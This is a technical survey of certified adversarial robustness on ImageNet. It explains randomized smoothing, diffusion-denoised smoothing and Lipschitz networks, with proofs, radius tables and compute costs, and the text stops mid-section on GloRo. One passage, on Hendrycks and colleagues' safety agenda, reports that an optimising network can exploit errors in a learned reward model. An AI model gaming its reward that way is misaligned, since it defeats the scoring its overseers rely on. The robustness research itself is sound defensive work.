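# Certified robustness on ImageNet since 2021: diffusion-denoised smoothing, Lipschitz networks and the gap to accuracy under attack

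## Robustness certificates and the size of the changes they cover

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given picture below a stated size can alter the label a given classifier returns. Since 2021, most of the progress in certification on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, has come from two methods. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of the picture, and the most frequent label becomes the output. Recent versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network built for generating images. The second method uses Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate as the picture changes. Both methods certify only very small changes, and they certify fewer pictures than survive the best known attacks.

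### ImageNet and adversarial examples

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means the dataset of an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use since 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep secret. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label. The labels are good (a hand check of 1,500 test images found five errors), but the classes are fine-grained and include 120 dog breeds. Because the test labels are secret, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) uses the validation images as its test set for most experiments, and later papers mostly do the same. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered validation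 images that a classifier labels correctly.

Very small changes to an image can fool a network that has high clean accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. They used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model misclassify them.

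Accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of this weakness. In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains a network's vulnerability to small changes mostly by its number of inputs. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input moves by ε in the unfavourable direction, the sum moves by εmn. The effect grows with n, which is very large for a photograph, even though no single input changes by more than ε. The paper's attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every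 value a fixed distance in that direction. Moving each value by one grey level out of 255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

### What a certificate proves

To prove anything about attacks, one first has to say which attacks count. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey whose leaderboard runs to August 2022, give the usual version: the attacker knows the network completely, weights included, and may choose any altered image within a distance ε of the original. Two measures of distance matter most here. For a change δ to an image with d values, they are

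‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. A bound on it allows a large change to a few pixel values or a tiny change to all of them. A bound on the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately, regardless of how many values change. The radius ε is the largest change considered, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at an image x if it gives every image within ε of x the same label as x. A certificate is a radius for which someone has proved this. The label need not be correct, so a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate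 at radius ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are different properties. A network trained against attacks may be very hard to fool, yet have no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

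The quantity everyone would like to know is true robust accuracy: the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly under every allowed change. For large networks nobody can compute it. What researchers can do is bracket it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images still classified correctly after a given attack. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share that no allowed change can cause to be misclassified. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example, as often happens. Li and colleagues describe a long contest in which better attacks broke defences that had withstood earlier ones. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. When a method fails to certify an image, either an adversarial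 example exists or the method is too loose to rule one out, and most methods cannot distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. An attack at radius ε makes it get 300 of those wrong, so accuracy under attack is 50%. A certification method proves that 350 of the remaining 500 are safe at that radius, so certified accuracy is 35%. True robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%, because the other 150 images are undecided. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one, without any change to the classifier.

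Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy only if both are measured on the same classifier, with the same norm and radius. Published comparisons often don't meet this condition. For example, Li and colleagues compare the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images, with the much higher accuracy that other networks keep under strong attack. This fairly compares what the two research programmes have achieved, but part of the gap comes from differences between the networks rather than from loose proofs.

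### How small the usual radii are

An ImageNet classifier typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount t, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 388t, because the square root of 150,528 is about 388. An all-black image and an all-white one, whose values differ by 1, are therefore about 388 apart. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports results at ℓ2 radii from 0.5 to 3, the usual range for smoothing. Work on Lipschitz networks mostly uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

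| ℓ2 radius ε | Change per value if spread evenly (grey levels out of 255) | Values that could each move one full grey level | Black pixels that could turn white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.09 | 1,296 (0.9%) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 16,256 (11%) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 65,025 (43%) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | all | 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | all | 3 |
| 6.1 | 4.0 | all | 12 |

These changes are visually small. At the first three radii, an attacker who spread the change evenly would move each value by less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. An attacker who concentrated it could turn only a few pixels from black to white. Turning one black pixel white moves three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds a radius of 1. The largest radius in common use, 3, allows exactly three such pixels out of 50,176. Brightening the whole picture by one percent of its range is a change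 of about 3.9, which is larger than every radius from 0.5 to 3.

However, a change that looks small to a person can still fool a network. Carlini and colleagues note that at ε = 0.5, modern undefended classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under attack. A certificate at that radius therefore rules out attacks that work in practice.

The last row of the table is for comparison with attack research. The usual ℓ∞ benchmark on ImageNet lets an attacker change every value by up to 4/255, and a change that uses the whole allowance has an ℓ2 size of 6.1. Because ‖δ‖₂ is never more than √d times ‖δ‖∞, a certificate for ℓ2 radius r also covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d. For r = 0.5 that is 0.33/255, about a twelfth of the attack benchmark. Reaching 4/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest that smoothing papers commonly report.

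The bound used in this conversion is tight, since a change that moves every value by the same amount reaches it exactly. Li and colleagues cite experiments and theory indicating that, for standard smoothing methods, converting an ℓ2 radius in this way gives the best ℓ∞ certificate available. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is worse still, since an ℓ∞ certificate of 4/255 by itself guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 4/255, or 0.016. Accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 therefore measure robustness to very different threats, and comparing them without the conversion is misleading.

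A fixed ℓ2 radius also covers less visible change as images grow. Li and colleagues list 36/255 among the standard ℓ2 radii for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. An evenly spread change of that size moves each value by 0.65 grey levels on CIFAR-10, against 0.09 on ImageNet. If a 32×32 image with a faint pattern drawn on it is enlarged to 224×224, the pattern looks the same but its ℓ2 size is seven times larger.

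### The position in 2021

Certification methods fall into three families. Randomized smoothing, the sampling approach, estimates how often a classifier gives each label under random noise and uses those frequencies to derive a radius within which the most frequent label cannot change. Lipschitz methods bound how much a network can magnify a change to its input, then compare that bound with the gap between the two highest class scores. The third family works through the network's layers to bound the outputs that allowed input changes could produce (bound propagation) or to determine them exactly (exact verification).

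In 2021 only sampling gave useful ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in practice its worst-case running time grows very quickly with the size of the network. Li and colleagues put its practical limit at around 100,000 neurons, and only for networks trained to make verification easier. The form of bound propagation that needs the least computation can run on ImageNet-sized networks, but its bounds there are too loose to certify anything useful. Lipschitz methods had only reached Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with smaller pictures and fewer classes. The leaderboard has one deterministic result on full ImageNet, from a special form of smoothing, but it is for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), which few attack benchmarks use.

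Smoothing scaled because it needs only the labels a network outputs. It had two drawbacks. Its certificates rest on random samples, so they hold only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%, and ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so researchers trained special ones. Carlini and colleagues list eight methods of this kind from 2019 to 2022, the best of which certified 57% of test images at ε = 0.5. By 2020, researchers had also tried placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, but this did much worse.

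In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) set out goals for research on adversarial robustness. These goals are useful for judging later work, partly because Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, went on to lead the 2022 paper on diffusion denoisers.

They first asked for broader definitions. Most research, they observed, studied attackers confined to small ℓp changes (the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and they advised against relying too heavily on "any one particular simplification". They wanted work on attacks that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. In their examples, a malicious program does not have to be nearly identical to a harmless one to get past a detector, and someone trying to get a copyrighted image past a filter can rotate it or distort it in a new way.

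They also asked for more realistic assumptions about attackers and defenders. Many attacks assume full access to the network, but a real attacker may only be able to send queries to it, or may have no access at all. Defenders may have several cameras whose images they can check against each other, or a system that adapts while in use. Hendrycks and colleagues then suggested improving data, architectures, training methods and losses. After these suggestions, they wrote a single sentence on certification, saying that researchers could improve certifications so that models have verifiable robustness. They set no target radius or accuracy.

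The paper's two requests most relevant to certificates are in tension. Proving robustness at a larger ℓ2 radius improves certification, but it is also more work on the simplification the paper warns about. The paper also explains why this matters beyond image filters. If one network scores another's behaviour, and the second is optimising its score, the second can gain from any input that the first wrongly rates highly. The paper therefore calls for learned reward functions to be adversarially robust as well. A search for such errors need not stay within a small distance of any particular input.

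## How diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies a prediction

In randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image x turns an existing classifier, the base classifier f, into a new one, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Whoever builds the classifier picks σ in advance and uses it for every image.

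An attacker who changes x by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how much the label frequencies can change. This overlap depends only on ‖δ‖₂/σ. At σ = 0.25 on an ImageNet picture, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.25 × 388 = 97, far larger than the attack. But its direction is random, so its standard deviation along any single direction, including the attacker's, is only 0.25. Smoothing therefore certifies radii of a few σ, not radii close to 97.

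### The theorem

Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this construction, but their radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest possible one. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability pA, and gives the runner-up label with probability pB. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

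R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. If there are only two labels, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With this shorter formula, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires f to give 97.7% of noisy copies the same label. The requirement drops to 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1, but more noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

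### Why it holds

The shortest proof uses a property of smoothed probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that f assigns a particular label to a noisy copy of x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when x moves by δ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proved this independently.

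The theorem follows from that fact. A change δ can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability by at most the same amount. The gap between the two values therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖₂/σ, so the prediction cannot change until 2‖δ‖₂/σ reaches Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

This fact follows from finding the most fragile possible base classifier. When x moves a tiny step in some direction, noisy copies far out in that direction become more likely, and copies on the opposite side become less likely. For a given pA, the probability of A therefore falls fastest if f assigns A to exactly the copies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the step, on the side away from the step. With any other A-region, swapping some of it for points further back would make the fall steeper. For the flat-boundary classifier, pA = Φ(distance to the boundary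 / σ), so Φ⁻¹(pA) falls at a rate of exactly 1/σ, and it can't fall faster for any other classifier.

The flat-boundary classifier also shows that the radius is tight. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its prediction. Certifying a larger radius for the same σ therefore requires knowing more about f than these two probabilities. When f is linear, R equals the exact distance to its decision boundary. A deep network is not linear, so its smoothed version may well be robust beyond R, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

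### Certifying one image by sampling

For a neural network nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running f on many noisy copies, in a procedure that later smoothing papers mostly reuse:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (they used 100), run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
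3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, meaning a value that exceeds the true pA with probability at most 0.001. Take one minus this bound as the upper bound on pB.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate because a label can win the first batch partly by luck, and estimating its probability from the same copies would then give too high a value. Abstentions count as failures in certified accuracy.

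Suppose σ = 0.25, N = 10,000 and 9,900 copies get the candidate label. The observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 0.58, but the procedure uses the lower confidence bound, about 0.9865, and returns 0.55.

Step 3 is conservative because it treats all the remaining votes as if they belonged to one rival. This hardly matters when pA is near 1. But when pA = 0.6 and no rival is above 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.95σ and the simplified one only 0.25σ, so the method loses most of the radius on images where f's votes are spread over many labels.

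The 0.001 is a probability over the noise draws. For 1,000 images certified this way, the expected number of radii that are too large is at most one. Higher confidence requires more computation, which Brau and colleagues count among smoothing's drawbacks, but the increase is small. When all votes agree, the number of copies needed for a given radius grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over the failure probability, so lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies.

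Labelling an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the leading label if it is clearly ahead of the second, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

The certificate guarantees that an attack within the radius won't change the answer of g, the ideal classifier with infinitely many votes, but the actual procedure may still abstain. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to push pA down to barely more than half. The answer of g is then still correct, but a vote among a finite number of copies is nearly tied, so the procedure will often abstain.

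### The ceiling on the radius

R grows without limit as pA approaches 1, but a finite sample can never show that pA is 1. The best possible outcome is that all N copies get the same label, which would happen with probability pᴺ if the true probability were p. At a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on pA is then the p for which pᴺ = 0.001, or 0.001^(1/N).

Carlini and colleagues used N = 10,000 on ImageNet, which gives a bound of 0.9993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2, no image can get a radius above 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25, however robust the classifier is.

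| Noisy copies N, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

This ceiling explains why published curves decline gently and then fall straight to zero. Carlini and colleagues certify nothing at radius 1 with σ = 0.25, or at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, because those radii lie above the ceiling, not because the classifier suddenly becomes fragile there.

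Drawing more samples is a very inefficient way to increase the certified radius. When the votes are unanimous, a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 copies, 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. The number grows this quickly because the Gaussian has a thin tail. Each further σ of radius requires showing that f errs on a far smaller share of the copies, and rare errors take many draws to rule out. Researchers therefore reach large radii by raising σ, which reduces accuracy.

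Some of the sampling is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the standard Clopper-Pearson confidence bound is more conservative than it has to be. Because the count can take only N + 1 values, the bound cannot have exactly the intended failure rate for every pA, and for pA above the ceiling it never fails. Voráček adds a random number to the calculation, which makes the failure rate exactly 0.001 for every pA and gives radii that are at least as large on average. The gain at the ceiling is slight. For 10,000 unanimous votes, the median random draw raises the certified radius from 3.20σ to about 3.23σ.

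Voráček's other improvement saves more computation. Most papers only test whether an image can be certified at a particular radius, and for many images this is clear long before the last copy. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid when it is checked repeatedly to decide when to stop, because each check adds a chance of error. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which stay valid at every step simultaneously. One version imagines a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if pA had a certain value. If the gambler's money grows a thousandfold, that value is almost certainly wrong, since in a fair game this happens with probability at most 0.001. On CIFAR-10 this method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image could be certified at radius 0.5 and about 2,100 at radius 2, compared with the usual fixed 100,000. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976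 and 4,623.

### Denoised smoothing

The theorem holds for any f, but ordinary classifiers label noisy images too inconsistently to get useful radii, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network on noisy images for each σ.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone. They put a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image behind a noisy one, in front of it, and treated the pair as the base classifier:

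f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η)).

For ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

They trained one denoiser per noise level and tried two training goals. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The second trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives both images the same label, because a denoised image can be close to the original pixel by pixel and still lose the detail that decides the label. On ImageNet they trained with the first goal and then fine-tuned with the second. Fine-tuning needs gradients from the classifier, which an outside user of a commercial service doesn't have. Training against a stand-in classifier worked nearly as well, with 31% certified accuracy instead of 33%, and they applied this method to image-labelling services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and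 Clarifai.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues kept this design and replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. They write that the method needs "no new technical ideas". For ImageNet, they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier, without training either model themselves.

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In training, each clean image x becomes

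xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where t is a timestep and αₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows. The network learns to estimate x from xₜ and t. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues use it only once per noisy copy.

The one thing to fix is a mismatch in scale. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full brightness, whereas a diffusion model expects the image to have shrunk by a factor √α. Dividing xₜ by √α gives x plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α, so the right timestep is the one where

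σ² = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(1 + σ²).

Smoothing papers quote σ for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the diffusion model works on values from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5, which gives α = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The other two standard noise levels, 0.5 and 1, become 1 and 2, which give α = 0.5 and 0.2.

For σ = 0.25, the method rescales the image's pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and adds noise of standard deviation 0.5 to make each noisy copy. It multiplies the result by √0.8 ≈ 0.894, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.447. The diffusion network then runs once, at the timestep where α is 0.8, and predicts the noise. The method subtracts 0.447 times this prediction from the scaled noisy copy and divides by 0.894 to estimate the clean image. BEiT classifies this estimate, and the method records the label.

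After 10,000 copies, the sampling procedure returns a radius on the −1 to 1 scale. Halving it gives the radius for pixel values from 0 to 1, and without this step the reported radius would be twice as large as the proof allows. If the votes are unanimous, the halved radius is 3.2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.80, the same ceiling as before.

### Why a poor denoiser cannot make the certificate false

Many earlier defences that attackers broke also cleaned images before classifying them. Those defences relied on the cleaning step to remove the attacker's change, whereas denoised smoothing uses the denoiser only to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The certificate is still valid even if the denoiser fails to remove that noise.

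The theorem allows f to be any function, deterministic or random, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together, however badly the denoiser performs. If the denoiser blurs a dog so much that BEiT's votes are split among several breeds, the radius shrinks or the procedure abstains. If it turns most copies of the dog into a convincing cat, the procedure may certify "cat", a valid certificate for a wrong label. In the extreme case where it outputs a blank grey square for every input, the classifier gives every picture the same label and every certificate has the largest radius the procedure can give, but clean accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.1%.

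For the same reason, the guarantee still holds when the timestep doesn't exactly match σ. The match is usually approximate because diffusion models have a finite list of timesteps, and the denoiser may work slightly less well as a result. The proof does require the copies to carry independent Gaussian noise with the stated σ, which computer arithmetic only approximates. The guarantee covers the denoiser, classifier and voting together, while BEiT on its own remains as easy to fool as before.

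### One step or many, one noise level or many

Denoising in a single step works best here, even though generating an image in a single step gives poor results. In the usual chain, each step estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues argue that every step can lose information about the original. In their examples at σ = 1, the one-step results are blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full chain produces sharp images with invented details and sometimes shows a different object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over the steps.

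*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that one-step denoising approximates the mean of the distribution from which the full chain draws its result. The one-step image is blurry because it approximates an average over all plausible originals, while the full chain produces a sharp image that may be the wrong original.

Still, the evidence on this point is thin. Carlini and colleagues state that classifiers are more accurate on one-step images than on images from the full random chain, but they publish no accuracy figures for that comparison. They do publish figures for a different multi-step method, and there one step loses. The EDM sampler, a deterministic procedure that adds no fresh noise, takes 18 steps and runs the diffusion network 35 times. On CIFAR-10, ordinary classifiers labelled its output more accurately at every noise level:

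| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

These are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies, but they suggest that the full chain loses accuracy because of the fresh noise it adds, not the number of steps. The gains are largest for the weaker classifier under heavy noise, reaching 18 points for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1. At low noise, one step is nearly as accurate. For the transformer at σ = 0.25, the gain is about one point and takes 35 times as much denoising computation.

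In a second experiment, Carlini and colleagues investigated why a diffusion model used once should outperform a denoiser built for that job. They trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training, then measured a vision transformer's accuracy on the denoised images.

| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
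| Only the level used in the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1 together | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Each of the three models in the first row was trained at a single noise level, like the denoisers of Salman and colleagues. At that level, each is less accurate than every model in the table trained on a range of levels, by up to 12 points. These single-level models do very poorly at other levels; the one trained at σ = 0.25 gets 16.2% at σ = 0.5. The benefit of a wider training range levels off once it covers the noise levels of interest, and at σ = 1 training on the full range does slightly worse than training on the range from 0 to 1. Training on a range is also more practical, because one published model works for every σ.

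The classifier also matters, because denoised images are blurrier than the photographs it was trained on. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on denoised images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8% for the Wide-ResNet, but only from 63.0% to 65.5% for the transformer, which had been pretrained on much more data. On ImageNet, *DiffSmooth* reran the one-step method with ResNet-50 instead of BEiT and certified 49% at radius 0.5. The method certified 71% with BEiT, and Salman and colleagues had reached 33% with ResNet-50 and custom denoisers. If those three figures are comparable, the better classifier contributed more of the improvement than the better denoiser.

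### Computing time per certified image

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds "per image" on an A100 GPU at a batch size of 32. Certifying an image takes longer because it requires running the pipeline 10,000 times. It is unclear from the text whether the 1.5 seconds covers one noisy copy or a batch of 32. Certification would take 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours, if it covers one copy, and 470 seconds, or about 8 minutes, if it covers a batch, since 10,000 copies fill 313 batches.

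Zhang and colleagues timed the same one-step procedure on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. Denoising took 553 seconds and classifying with ResNet-50 took 11, about 9 minutes in total, so the diffusion model accounted for 98% of the time. The 1.5 seconds is therefore almost certainly the time for a batch, or roughly 0.05 seconds per copy.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues, using older hardware and no denoiser, needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for ten times as many copies. The diffusion version is over 40 times slower per copy.

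Certifying one image takes 8 minutes, so the 1,000 test images that Carlini and colleagues used take about five and a half days of GPU time for one noise level. All 50,000 validation images would take nine months, so results in this field come from samples of 500 or 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, certifying a radius of 4σ with one-step denoising would take close to three hours per image, and a radius of 5σ about 13 days, even if every vote agreed. Replacing the single step with 35 evaluations, as in the EDM sampler, would make an ordinary 10,000-copy certificate take about four and a half hours. Labelling an image with 100 copies and no certificate takes around 5 seconds with one-step denoising.

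## How Lipschitz networks certify a prediction

Smoothing takes thousands of noisy copies per image because nobody knows how quickly an ordinary network's output can change. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on that rate, so a single run gives both the label and a certificate, without smoothing's 0.1% chance of error. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) certified all 50,000 validation images in under a minute, compared with about nine months for one-step diffusion denoising. Lipschitz networks are hard to train because they must distinguish 1,000 classes under a strict limit on their rate of change.

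### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes. The network is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every image x and every change δ.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The margin M(x) is the top class's score on input x minus the runner-up's.

An attacker who changes the image by δ can move the score list by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to spend that distance is to lower the top score by L‖δ‖₂/√2 and raise a rival's by the same amount, since the squares of these two changes add up to (L‖δ‖₂)². The margin then shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖₂, so the label cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is below

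R = M(x) / (√2·L).

With L = 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing rests on the same argument, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the class score. The smoothing formula has 2 in place of √2 because its limit applies to each class's score separately rather than to the whole list of scores.

A large margin does not certify a large radius unless L is small, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image but certified a radius of about 0.24.

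Many implementations use a slightly tighter bound, which replaces √2·L with a separate constant Kᵢⱼ for each pair of classes. The last layer usually computes the score for class i as the dot product of a feature vector and a weight vector wᵢ, so the difference between scores i and j changes at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ times as fast as the features. Kᵢⱼ is this factor multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, so two classes with similar weights need a smaller margin to certify the same radius.

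### Why multiplying layer constants fails for ordinary networks

A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.007, a twentieth of 36/255.

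A network's true constant may be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Five such pairs make a ten-layer network with a true constant of 1 and a bound of 1,024. Real networks are less extreme, but the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

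Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. A better estimate would not be enough, because ordinary training does not move the decision boundary away from the images.

Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by using layers for which the product is accurate. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1, and a chain of orthogonal layers of any length has a constant of exactly 1. A layer whose largest singular value is 1 would also satisfy the bound, but if its other singular values were near zero, it would erase most of the differences between images that the classifier needs.

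### Three ways to control the constant

A penalty in the loss is the loosest way to control a network's Lipschitz constant. Parseval networks, an early design that Brau and colleagues describe, add a multiple of the sum of squared entries of WᵀW − I to the loss, where W is a layer's weight matrix. This sum is zero only when W is orthogonal. Because training also tries to reduce classification error, W never becomes exactly orthogonal.

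GloRo, a 2021 method from Klas Leino and colleagues, estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and puts the product of these constants into the loss, without requiring orthogonal layers. It estimates each constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix W and its transpose Wᵀ until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Power iteration takes little compute, but it approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radii too large.

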